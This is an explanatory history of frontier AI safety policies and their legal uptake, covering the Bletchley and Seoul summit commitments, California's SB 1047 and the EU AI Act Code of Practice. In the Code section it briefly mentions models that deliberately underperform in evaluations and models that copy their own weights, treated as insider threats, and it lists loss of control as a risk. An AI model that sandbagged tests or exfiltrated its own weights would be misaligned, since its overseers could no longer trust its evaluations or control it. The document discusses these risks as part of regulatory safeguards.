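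*Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a similar ranking but a much harsher verdict. MIRI regards developing smarter-than-human AI as unacceptably dangerous, and its Nate Soares considered none of the policies close to adequate. Matthew Gray, who read them more closely for the same article, pointed out that written answers offer little to evaluate unless a company resists the questions. If one company offers up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another offers up to $20,000, the difference hardly shows which is safer. Soares wanted the government to appoint panels of independent actuaries to estimate the risk each company posed, so that the public would not have to rely on the companies' own claims. The government had suggested outside verification but had not proposed to carry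 out or commission such an assessment itself.

In March 2024 IAPS compared Anthropic's policy with seven of the UK government's more detailed recommendations on scaling. It praised Anthropic for planning for a pause and for requiring safeguards to achieve a stated result. But the policy mentioned consulting governments only for emergencies in which Anthropic wanted to loosen its rules, and it planned outside verification of test results only from ASL-4. IAPS wanted verification to begin at ASL-3 and Anthropic to notify governments at a similar point.

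IAPS objected most to the thresholds. Anthropic had tentatively suggested that a model would reach ASL-4 when AI became the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. IAPS cited an estimate that the chance of a biological weapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people is above 1 per cent a year even without AI. AI would therefore have to add roughly another percentage point before the strictest safeguards applied. In 1991 the UK Health and Safety Executive had set the maximum tolerable risk for events on that scale at 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundred times lower. Anthropic's threshold would also rise with the risk from other sources. If that risk reached 10 per cent, AI could add another 10 percentage points before a model counted as ASL-4.

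The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because industrial limits normally apply to the risk that remains after safeguards, whereas an ASL threshold determines when new safeguards are needed. The objection to a moving baseline holds despite this difference.

### What the states agreed at Bletchley

The governments at Bletchley asked more of AI companies than they committed to do themselves. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and said the developers of these models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They also resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies suited to their own circumstances, and meet again in 2024.

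In the Bletchley Declaration, the states only "encourage" transparency and accountability about companies' plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The declaration does not mention responsible scaling or set thresholds or conditions for a pause. It also does not require countries to pass laws or make companies write policies.

The discussions at the summit went further than the declaration. Donelan chaired a session on responsible scaling, which concluded that company policies were "just the baseline" and did not replace regulation, according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. There was also a suggestion that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer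 proved it safe, at least above certain capability thresholds. Miotti had demanded much the same reversal of the burden of proof about two weeks earlier. The summaries were not binding and do not identify who held which view, but they are evidence against the critics' fear that governments would accept company policies as a substitute for law.

A smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, met the companies on the second day to discuss testing. In the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluators test frontier models before and after release. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to build capacity for these tests. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted that it was unclear which models the plan covered or when testing would happen. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16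 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* later cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four major developers that had agreed to open their systems for testing had not yet given the institute access before release.

A week after the summit, a minister told the House of Commons that responsible capability scaling was "a kind of smoke alarm" for developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). The comparison is incomplete because METR also wanted developers to decide beforehand what they would do when a warning came.

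### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included all seven companies that had published policies for the Bletchley summit, along with xAI, IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

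In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (full text in AGORA, 2024), each company promises to assess the severe risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also promises to set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. A threshold can refer to a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. The company has to explain how it chose its thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. It should seek advice from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate.

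The company must also describe the safeguards that will keep risks below its thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", it promises not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards can keep the risk below the thresholds.

This promise concerns the risk that remains after safeguards, so a company does not have to stop just because its model has a dangerous ability. Suppose that Larkfield sets its threshold at a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a deadly biological attack. Its experts put the risk from the unprotected model at 1 in 1,000. If Larkfield believes that its filters cut the risk by 95 per cent, the remaining risk is 1 in 20,000, and it can release the model. If it believes that they cut the risk only by half, the remaining risk is 1 in 2,000, and it has to hold the model back. The decision depends on how well the filters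 work, which the commitments leave Larkfield to judge.

The signatories also promised to follow these commitments, to assign staff and resources to them, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. They could withhold details whose publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, but should still share them with trusted actors such as their home governments. They would also publicly explain any changes to their approach, which partly met METR's demand for openness about amendments.

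The provision on outside checks is the weakest. Companies have to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their risks, frameworks and compliance. A company that involves no outsiders can satisfy this by saying so. The British guide had suggested that companies notify governments when a model reached a threshold, but the Seoul text has no such provision.

The states' commitment was looser. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they aimed to work with companies, academics and civil society to develop proposals for discussion before the French summit.

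### Who published a policy

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies when they signed. When the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, roughly ten of the 16 original signatories had published one, counting a document that xAI labelled a draft. Four more companies signed later, for a total of 20. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with policies. Ten were original signatories, and the other two were Magic and NVIDIA. METR listed no policy from IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai.

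Some of the published policies omit conditions for halting development or deployment, which were central to what the companies accepted in principle at Seoul. METR found conditions for halting both in the policies of only six original signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development, and Cohere had neither. Without such conditions, outsiders have no way of knowing what would make a company stop.

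No government could penalise a company for missing the deadline or publishing a thin document. Watchdog groups later graded the signatories, which gave the companies some incentive to comply. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Britain later planned a law but had not passed one by the end of 2025.

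### Why an unenforceable text mattered for later law

Before Seoul, a legislator who wanted to require frontier AI safety policies could draw mainly on a few companies' own documents, METR's proposal and a British list of options. The Seoul text turned these into a single list of promises that major developers on three continents had accepted. The developers promised to publish their policies, cover specified matters in them and comply with them, so lawmakers could make each promise a legal duty with a penalty for breaking it.

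In the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said at the time that the Seoul commitments would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

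The Seoul commitments closely resemble later rules. Signatories promised to set out thresholds and follow their own frameworks, as California's SB 53 later required, and the call for thresholds that can be assessed resembles the EU Code's requirement for measurable tiers. Before either summit, however, Anthropic's policy already contained thresholds and a promise to pause, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the later rules borrowed from Seoul. But Stelling and colleagues, who studied twelve frameworks that companies published after Seoul, report that such frameworks serve as a source and point of reference for legislation. The Seoul deadline therefore probably influenced the law partly by giving legislators more company documents to work from.

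The commitments also made it harder for the companies that signed them to argue that a law requiring safety frameworks was unworkable, because they had already publicly agreed to publish and follow such frameworks. They could still object to fines, inspections or stricter thresholds. The Seoul text was less useful to legislators who wanted more than the companies had offered, because it sets no minimum level of safety.

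## California's failed bill SB 1047, 2023 to 2024

California's attempt to write frontier AI safety policies into law began before any company had published one. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, released an outline bill, SB 294, in September 2023. TIME reported on it on 13 September, six days before Anthropic released its policy. Wiener's office said in a press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, that the bill would make AI developers "practice responsible scaling" by testing their most advanced models and telling the state how they would respond to any dangers. METR cited the press release in a post on scaling policies later that month.

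The two proposals resembled each other partly because the same people worked on both. Wiener had consulted the Alignment Research Center, of which METR was then a part, and the press release quoted its founder, Paul Christiano, in support. Under SB 294, companies would have to state which risks they tested for, how they would respond to warning signs, and when they would consider it dangerous to add new capabilities. Wiener added audits, a body to review these plans, and liability for developers who took too few precautions.

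SB 294 was an "intent bill", which California lawmakers use to gather comments before they write a full text. Wiener introduced the full text as SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill.

### Which models the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2023 federal executive order, if the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered versions made by fine-tuning, or further training on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have been responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

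The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the most advanced models then available had used about a tenth of the operations set by the main threshold. The bill was therefore aimed at models not yet known to exist. Under the bill, a state agency could change the thresholds for operations from 2027, but only the legislature could change the dollar amounts, except to adjust them for inflation.

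The committee was less comfortable with the fine-tuning threshold. Leaked figures, which it thought roughly right, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. OpenAI said a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. On these figures, a user could alter a model with one 65-millionth as much data as its original training used, yet responsibility would pass from the developer to the user only if the fine-tuning used nearly a third as much computation as the original training. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after any fine-tuning below that threshold.

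### What developers had to do

SB 1047 would have required developers to write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a frontier AI safety policy, before starting to train a covered model. The protocol had to set out safeguards, a testing procedure, the conditions for shutting the model down and how the protocol could be amended. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to implement the protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance, review it every year and publish a copy. It could black out trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, but had to show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request.

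The tests concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and criminal conduct by a model acting with little human oversight, if either caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The term excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

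The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, in addition to following the protocol. They could not release a model, or use it for anything beyond training and testing, if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. They also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under their control.

Much of this came from the companies' own policies, but the bill was stricter on nearly every point.

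| Matter | Company policies | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised regular tests for dangerous capabilities | Records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests |
| Stopping | Anthropic promised to pause training if safeguards were not ready | A legal ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk |
| Amendments | Anthropic's board approved changes | Publication of changes within 30 days |
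| Outside checks | Anthropic planned outside verification of tests from ASL-4 | A yearly independent audit from 2026, with a published report |
| Breaking the policy | Public criticism | Court orders, damages and, in some cases, fines |

The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and protected employees who told the state about dangers. Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power would have had to check the identity of customers who could use it to train a covered model.

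The bill would have let the Attorney General seek a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. If that compute cost $200 million, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. The fines would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that ignored its protocol without causing such harm or creating such a threat could have faced a court order but not a fine.

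When judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models. This was the bill's main answer to the problem of companies writing themselves weak rules. Larkfield could still have set its threshold for biological risk at "five times as many" successful novices without an official's approval. But if someone then used its model in an attack, Larkfield would have had to defend that choice in court when a rival had set its threshold at "twice as many". The comparison would have helped less if every developer had chosen the same high threshold.

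### The August amendments

In June, the privacy committee removed an exemption for developers who certified, before training a model, that it would have no dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce had pointed out that developers could not test a model before it existed. The committee also made audits compulsory. The larger concessions to industry came in mid-August, when the bill passed the Assembly's Appropriations Committee.

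Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that one amendment removed criminal penalties for perjury, leaving only civil penalties for developers who lied to the authorities. Another removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed regulator that would have reviewed developers' yearly certificates of compliance and accredited their auditors. The amended bill gave some of the division's tasks to the state's existing Government Operations Agency and kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's definition of a covered model. Ari Kagan, who co-founded the AI toolmaker Momentum and supported the bill, told CalMatters (2024) that losing the division weakened it.

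The legislature also lowered the standard that developers had to meet. The June text required their protocols to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The final text required only "reasonable care", the negligence law standard under which a company must act as a careful one would. The legislature also limited fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. It added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning to the bill, which protected smaller firms that adapt other companies' models.

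The bill still required developers to write, publish and follow a protocol, and to be audited. It no longer created a specialist regulator, which might have learned over time to judge whether a protocol was any good. Auditors could have made some of those judgments, because they would have had to check compliance with every requirement, including the duty to take reasonable care.

### How the companies responded

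Anthropic had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and considered the August version about halfway to what it had asked for. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It noted that some developers still had no safety policy and that nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about their policies or test results. It also approved of tying liability to the quality of a company's safety protocol, because if the law required only disclosure, a company could announce very weak practices and face only public disapproval. It still worried that audits might stray from the core safety issues and that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

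OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day. OpenAI (2024) argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were national security matters for federal agencies, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision. This was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state bodies overseeing the protocols but not to anything the protocols had to contain.

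Meta's deputy chief privacy officer told Wiener that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and placed unrealistic obligations on open-source providers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Yet Meta was among the companies that promised in Seoul to set risk thresholds and publish a safety framework. Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns, ThePrint reported.

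### Open models

Meta and others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the best-known case that the bill would end this practice. Li (2024) argued in Fortune that no developer could foresee every misuse of its model, and that a compulsory "kill switch" would deter people from building on models that somebody else could turn off. She wrote that universities would suffer most because their students and researchers depend on open models.

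The kill switch argument was weak, because the privacy committee had said in June that developers would need to shut down only models they controlled. The wording at the time left some doubt because it applied "controlled by a developer" only to copies and modified versions, but the final text applied it to the original model as well. Li's warning that the bill would punish "budding coders" is also hard to reconcile with its $100 million threshold.

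Liability was a more serious concern. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and the bill required developers to assess that risk. Developers cannot recall an open model once it is released, or monitor and block its users as they can with a closed one. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that work on open models, supported the bill's aims but asked for changes to protect open-source developers. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argued that open weights improve security by letting outsiders find a model's flaws.

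Wiener said that he supported open source and did not want to shut it down. Yoshua Bengio was more candid about the burden on developers in a reply to Li that Wiener's office helped to place in Fortune. Bengio (2024) wrote that for open models much more advanced than existing ones, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise". He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. Its terms of use prohibited this, but nobody could now prevent it. The bill would probably have discouraged the open release of a model that could help to make a biological weapon, as its supporters intended. Its opponents' stronger objection was that legal uncertainty would also keep harmless models off the market.

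### Evidence, and the role of Congress

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, argued in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that the bill was premature because no standardised tests could yet establish whether a model might cause a critical harm. She also wrote that it neglected demonstrated problems such as discrimination and misinformation. In May, an industry coalition had argued in a letter from SIIA (2024) that California should wait for the federal standards agency to finish its work before considering safety protocols.

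In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but considered them probable enough to justify testing. Geoffrey Hinton, like Bengio, had won the Turing Award for work on the methods behind modern AI. The four professors called the bill the "bare minimum" because it required no licence, let companies assess their own risks and did not make them automatically liable for a catastrophe.

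The lack of settled tests is a good argument against prescribing particular ones, but SB 1047 did not prescribe any. Lofgren objected that firms would have to adhere to guidance that did not yet exist, but the final text required them only to "consider" it. Her point applies better to the ban on unreasonable risk, because a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable with little agreement among experts to guide it, and a developer could not have known in advance how the court would rule.

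Lofgren and other Californian members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. Like OpenAI, many critics wanted Congress to act instead. Wiener told CalMatters that he agreed and would probably not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had passed a law. Anthropic also saw the case for federal rules but doubted that Congress would act in time. The bill gave way to federal law wherever the two conflicted, so Congress could still have replaced it. More than two years later, Congress has still not required frontier AI safety policies.

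### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August, and the Senate by 29 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom (2024) focused his veto message on which models the bill covered. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

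His objection about model size had merit. The privacy committee itself thought that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations might one day be capable of critical harm. The state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but not the $100 million minimum. If a model cost $120 million to train and computing prices then fell by a fifth, a developer could build an equally dangerous one for $96 million and have no obligations under the bill.

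Newsom faulted the bill for leaving out small models, but that is a reason to cover more models and doesn't explain why the largest should go without rules in the meantime. It also conflicts with his complaint that the bill burdened large models. Covering small models would have placed duties on the start-ups and universities that opponents wanted to protect. His preference for judging a system by where it is used suits a hiring tool better than a general chatbot, which someone could ask for help with a pathogen in any setting.

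Newsom supported safety protocols in his veto message, writing that they "must be adopted" and calling for "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in national security. He wrote that a California-only law might well be justified if it was based on evidence and science. He raised no specific objection to the audits, the liability rules or the shutdown requirement, so legislators had little idea which parts of the bill he would sign. According to Wiener's office, he convened a group of experts, including Li, to advise on what should come next.

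## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, 2023 to 2026

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the European Union already had a law on the most advanced AI models. The AI Act had entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for these models began to apply a year later and bind any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The Act describes these duties in a few broad sentences and leaves the details of how to meet them to a code of practice. The experts who wrote the code put a frontier AI safety policy at its centre.

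### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 to regulate AI by its intended use. A company selling software to screen job applicants would have faced strict requirements, and one selling a spam filter almost none. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. In December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, the member states' governments agreed a negotiating position that would require general-purpose systems to meet some of the requirements for high-risk uses. The Commission would decide later which ones.

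The European Parliament went further in June 2023. Its version would have required developers of "foundation models", the usual term at the time, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, involve independent experts, and register their models in an EU database. In the autumn, negotiators for the Parliament and the governments moved towards a tiered scheme that reserved the strictest duties for the most powerful models.

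In November 2023, within weeks of signing the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They circulated a joint paper that proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would publish documentation on each model and would face no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and they worried about burdening European developers. Two of those developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against the rules. The proposal would have replaced legal duties with companies' promises, which was close to what critics of the first scaling policies had feared a month earlier.

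The Parliament refused, and the negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have legal duties, mainly on documentation and copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk would have four more, which became Article 55 of the Act:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour
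- to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use
- to track serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

France, Germany and Italy got their codes, but as a way of meeting legal duties that the Commission could enforce with fines.

Article 55 does not mention capability thresholds, a written policy or a pause, and it does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk may remain after mitigation. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, was to help developers and others draw up codes of practice that supplied this detail. The office had to take "international approaches" into account, which gave the drafters a legal reason to look at the Seoul commitments and the policies companies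 had already written. Developers also had a reason to cooperate, because the Commission could impose common rules under Article 56 if no adequate code was ready by August 2025.

### Drafting the Code

The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Three of the four working groups dealt with safety and security. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists their chairs as Matthias Samwald, Marietje Schaake and Yoshua Bengio, who had defended SB 1047. One of the six vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* puts the number of participants at nearly 1,000, including AI developers, academics, civil society organisations and national authorities. Model developers also had separate workshops.

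The drafters published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). They published the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and just over three weeks before the duties began to apply.

The Code of Practice included the safety and security framework from its first draft. Most of the leading developers had promised at Seoul to publish such a document by February 2025, so the drafters could require something that companies were already writing. The Code also influenced guidance for companies, as METR used the third draft and its own comparison of company policies to produce a template framework that any developer could adapt.

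The list of compulsory systemic risks shrank from six in the first draft to four in the final text. The first draft named cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. METR's template lists four for the third draft, and the final text keeps them: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and "harmful manipulation". Automated research remains as a possible source of loss of control, and discrimination is now an example for companies to consider when they look for further risks. A company must therefore set measurable tiers for manipulation, but it may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination.

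The drafters strengthened the requirement for independent evaluation, then partly relaxed it. Under the first draft, companies would have enabled independent assessment "as appropriate". The third draft made outside assessment of systemic risk before release the default. The final text still requires outside evaluators by default, but only to evaluate the model, so the company makes the wider judgement about risk.

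The public disclosure provisions shrank the most. The first draft called for companies to publish their frameworks and model reports with sensitive passages removed. The final text requires them to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The law firm Paul Weiss noted that the drafters had cut detail about what a framework must contain and relied more on general principles.

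### Did the Code go beyond the Act?

Industry complained throughout the drafting that the Code required more than the Act did. Google and Meta criticised the drafts early in 2025, and compulsory outside assessment was one of their main objections. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act's scope.

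The chairs did not answer this charge directly in the statement they issued with the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", and described the chapter as one voluntary way of complying with the Act. They also said they had assumed throughout that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They answer more specifically in the Code itself, where they cite the articles and recitals that support each commitment. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, help courts interpret its articles but cannot create duties by themselves.

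Recital 114, which the drafters cite repeatedly, supports the Code's requirement for a framework, since it gives "risk-management policies" as an example of how a developer might assess and mitigate systemic risk. It offers less support for requiring outside evaluators, because it mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, which suggests that internal testing could sometimes be enough. The Code makes outside evaluation the norm, and the companies' complaint about this was reasonable. A company that disagrees can decline to sign the Code, but this only helps to a limited extent, because the Commission treats the Code as adequate and will naturally compare any alternative with it.

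### Following the chapter as a signatory

The final chapter contains ten commitments. Seven steps cover the parts that turn a company policy into a legal instrument.

| Step | What the signatory does | Legal use of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Describes how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk, and gives the AI Office the full framework | Content duty and outside check |
| Set tiers | Defines and justifies measurable levels of risk and the safeguards each one needs | Content duty |
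| Evaluate | Tests the model as planned and normally brings in outside evaluators | Compliance duty and outside check |
| Decide | Proceeds only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable | Compliance duty |
| Report | Gives the AI Office its results and its reasons for release | Outside check |
| Update | Reviews the framework at least yearly and explains each change | Content duty and compliance duty |
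| Publish | Releases a summary where systemic risk makes this necessary | Weak publication duty |

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer with a one-page policy on biological risk, trains a model with systemic risk and signs the Code. It must approve a framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it.

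Larkfield's page would be far too short, because it covers only part of one of the four compulsory risks. Larkfield would have to add the other three, then look for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It would also have to write scenarios of how each risk it finds could cause harm. The framework must specify when Larkfield will run quick tests during a model's development, and what say, if any, governments and other outsiders have in its decisions. It must also go beyond most company policies by estimating when Larkfield expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

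#### Tiers and safety margins

For the four compulsory risks, Larkfield must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Instead of "significant help", Larkfield could define its upper tier as a doubling of the number of novices who succeed. It would then describe the safeguards that this tier requires and justify its claim that the remaining risk is acceptable.

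Larkfield must also add a safety margin for weak testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. Suppose 1.7 times as many novices succeed in its test, and its staff think better prompting could raise that figure by a fifth. The adjusted figure is 1.7 × 1.2 = 2.04, so Larkfield should treat the model as having reached the tier.

The Code allows Larkfield to choose "five times as many". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but argues that fixing the criteria beforehand prevents them from adjusting their tolerance when they want to release a model. This overstates the Code's effect, because Larkfield can update its framework at any time, with no waiting period before the update takes effect. It would, however, have to record how and why it had changed the tier and send the new version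 to the AI Office.

#### Evaluation

The Code is strictest about the other loopholes Larkfield could use. Testers must work at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and they must try to prevent the model from deliberately underperforming. They also need enough time. According to METR's summary of the Code, the recommended minimum is twenty business days of access before release, so an afternoon would be too short.

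Larkfield must normally use qualified outside evaluators who have no financial or management ties to it. It can do without them if an early search finds nobody suitable, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. A new model meets that standard for a given risk if it scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, creates no materially different way for the harm to occur, and shows no other sign of greater danger. The exemption for similarly safe models spares a company from repeating the whole process for a smaller version of an existing model.

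After testing, Larkfield estimates the probability and severity of each harm. The Code allows it to use either numbers or a judgement such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". Campos had criticised Anthropic's first policy for using "unlikely" in this way, and the drafters asked for less precision than he wanted.

#### The decision to proceed

Under the Code's version of the conditional pause, Larkfield may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the systemic risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve its safeguards and assess the risk again.

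Under the Code, Larkfield's chief executive could no longer settle the matter alone unless the company justified that arrangement. The Code presumes that a company has divided responsibility properly if, among other things, a board committee oversees systemic risk and the executive who monitors it does not also run research or products. A company can choose another structure if it shows that the structure suits the risk.

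The safeguards must include protecting the model's weights. Larkfield had promised to keep out "criminal groups", without saying how capable they were. The Code requires protection against at least a team of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. Larkfield must also guard against insiders, and the Code counts a model that copies its own weights as an insider. These security commitments do not apply if anyone can already download a more capable model.

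Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Code sets no penalty for a company that breaks its framework. The Commission can fine a company only for infringing the Act. If Larkfield released a model that its framework told it to withhold, the Commission would have to show that it had failed in a legal duty, such as the duty to mitigate systemic risk. The broken promise would be strong evidence but would not settle the case. Following the Code is not a complete defence either, because the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The duty to comply with a framework is therefore less direct in the EU than in California, where breaking the framework is itself an offence.

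#### The model report and later updates

By the time it releases the model, Larkfield must give the AI Office a model report. The report must justify the decision to proceed, identify conditions in which that justification would fail, and include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk. For each relevant evaluation, Larkfield must supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. An official who reads them may notice that the novices received vague questions or that the model had no internet access. Larkfield must also attach any available reports from its outside evaluators and describe its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

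The AI Office does not have to approve the report before Larkfield releases the model. If the office believes Larkfield is acting in good faith, the company can submit an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. An official may therefore discover a serious flaw in the tests after customers have started using the model.

Larkfield reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or a material change in risk. Each review covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, including any breaches and why they happened. Larkfield must also update the model report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is about to replace it, or it counts as similarly safe.

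The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Larkfield can remove commercially sensitive material from the summaries it publishes, and it initially decides whether publication is necessary. Customers and journalists might never learn that Larkfield had changed "twice as many" to "five times as many".

### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The list also includes Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, the two European developers that had lobbied against binding rules in 2023. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on it. The safety chapter has no practical effect on many of the smaller signatories, because it covers only models with systemic risk.

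xAI signed the safety and security chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It must therefore prove by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on those two subjects. Its choice suggests that a safety framework was not the hardest part of the Code for a developer to accept, though xAI had already promised at Seoul to write one.

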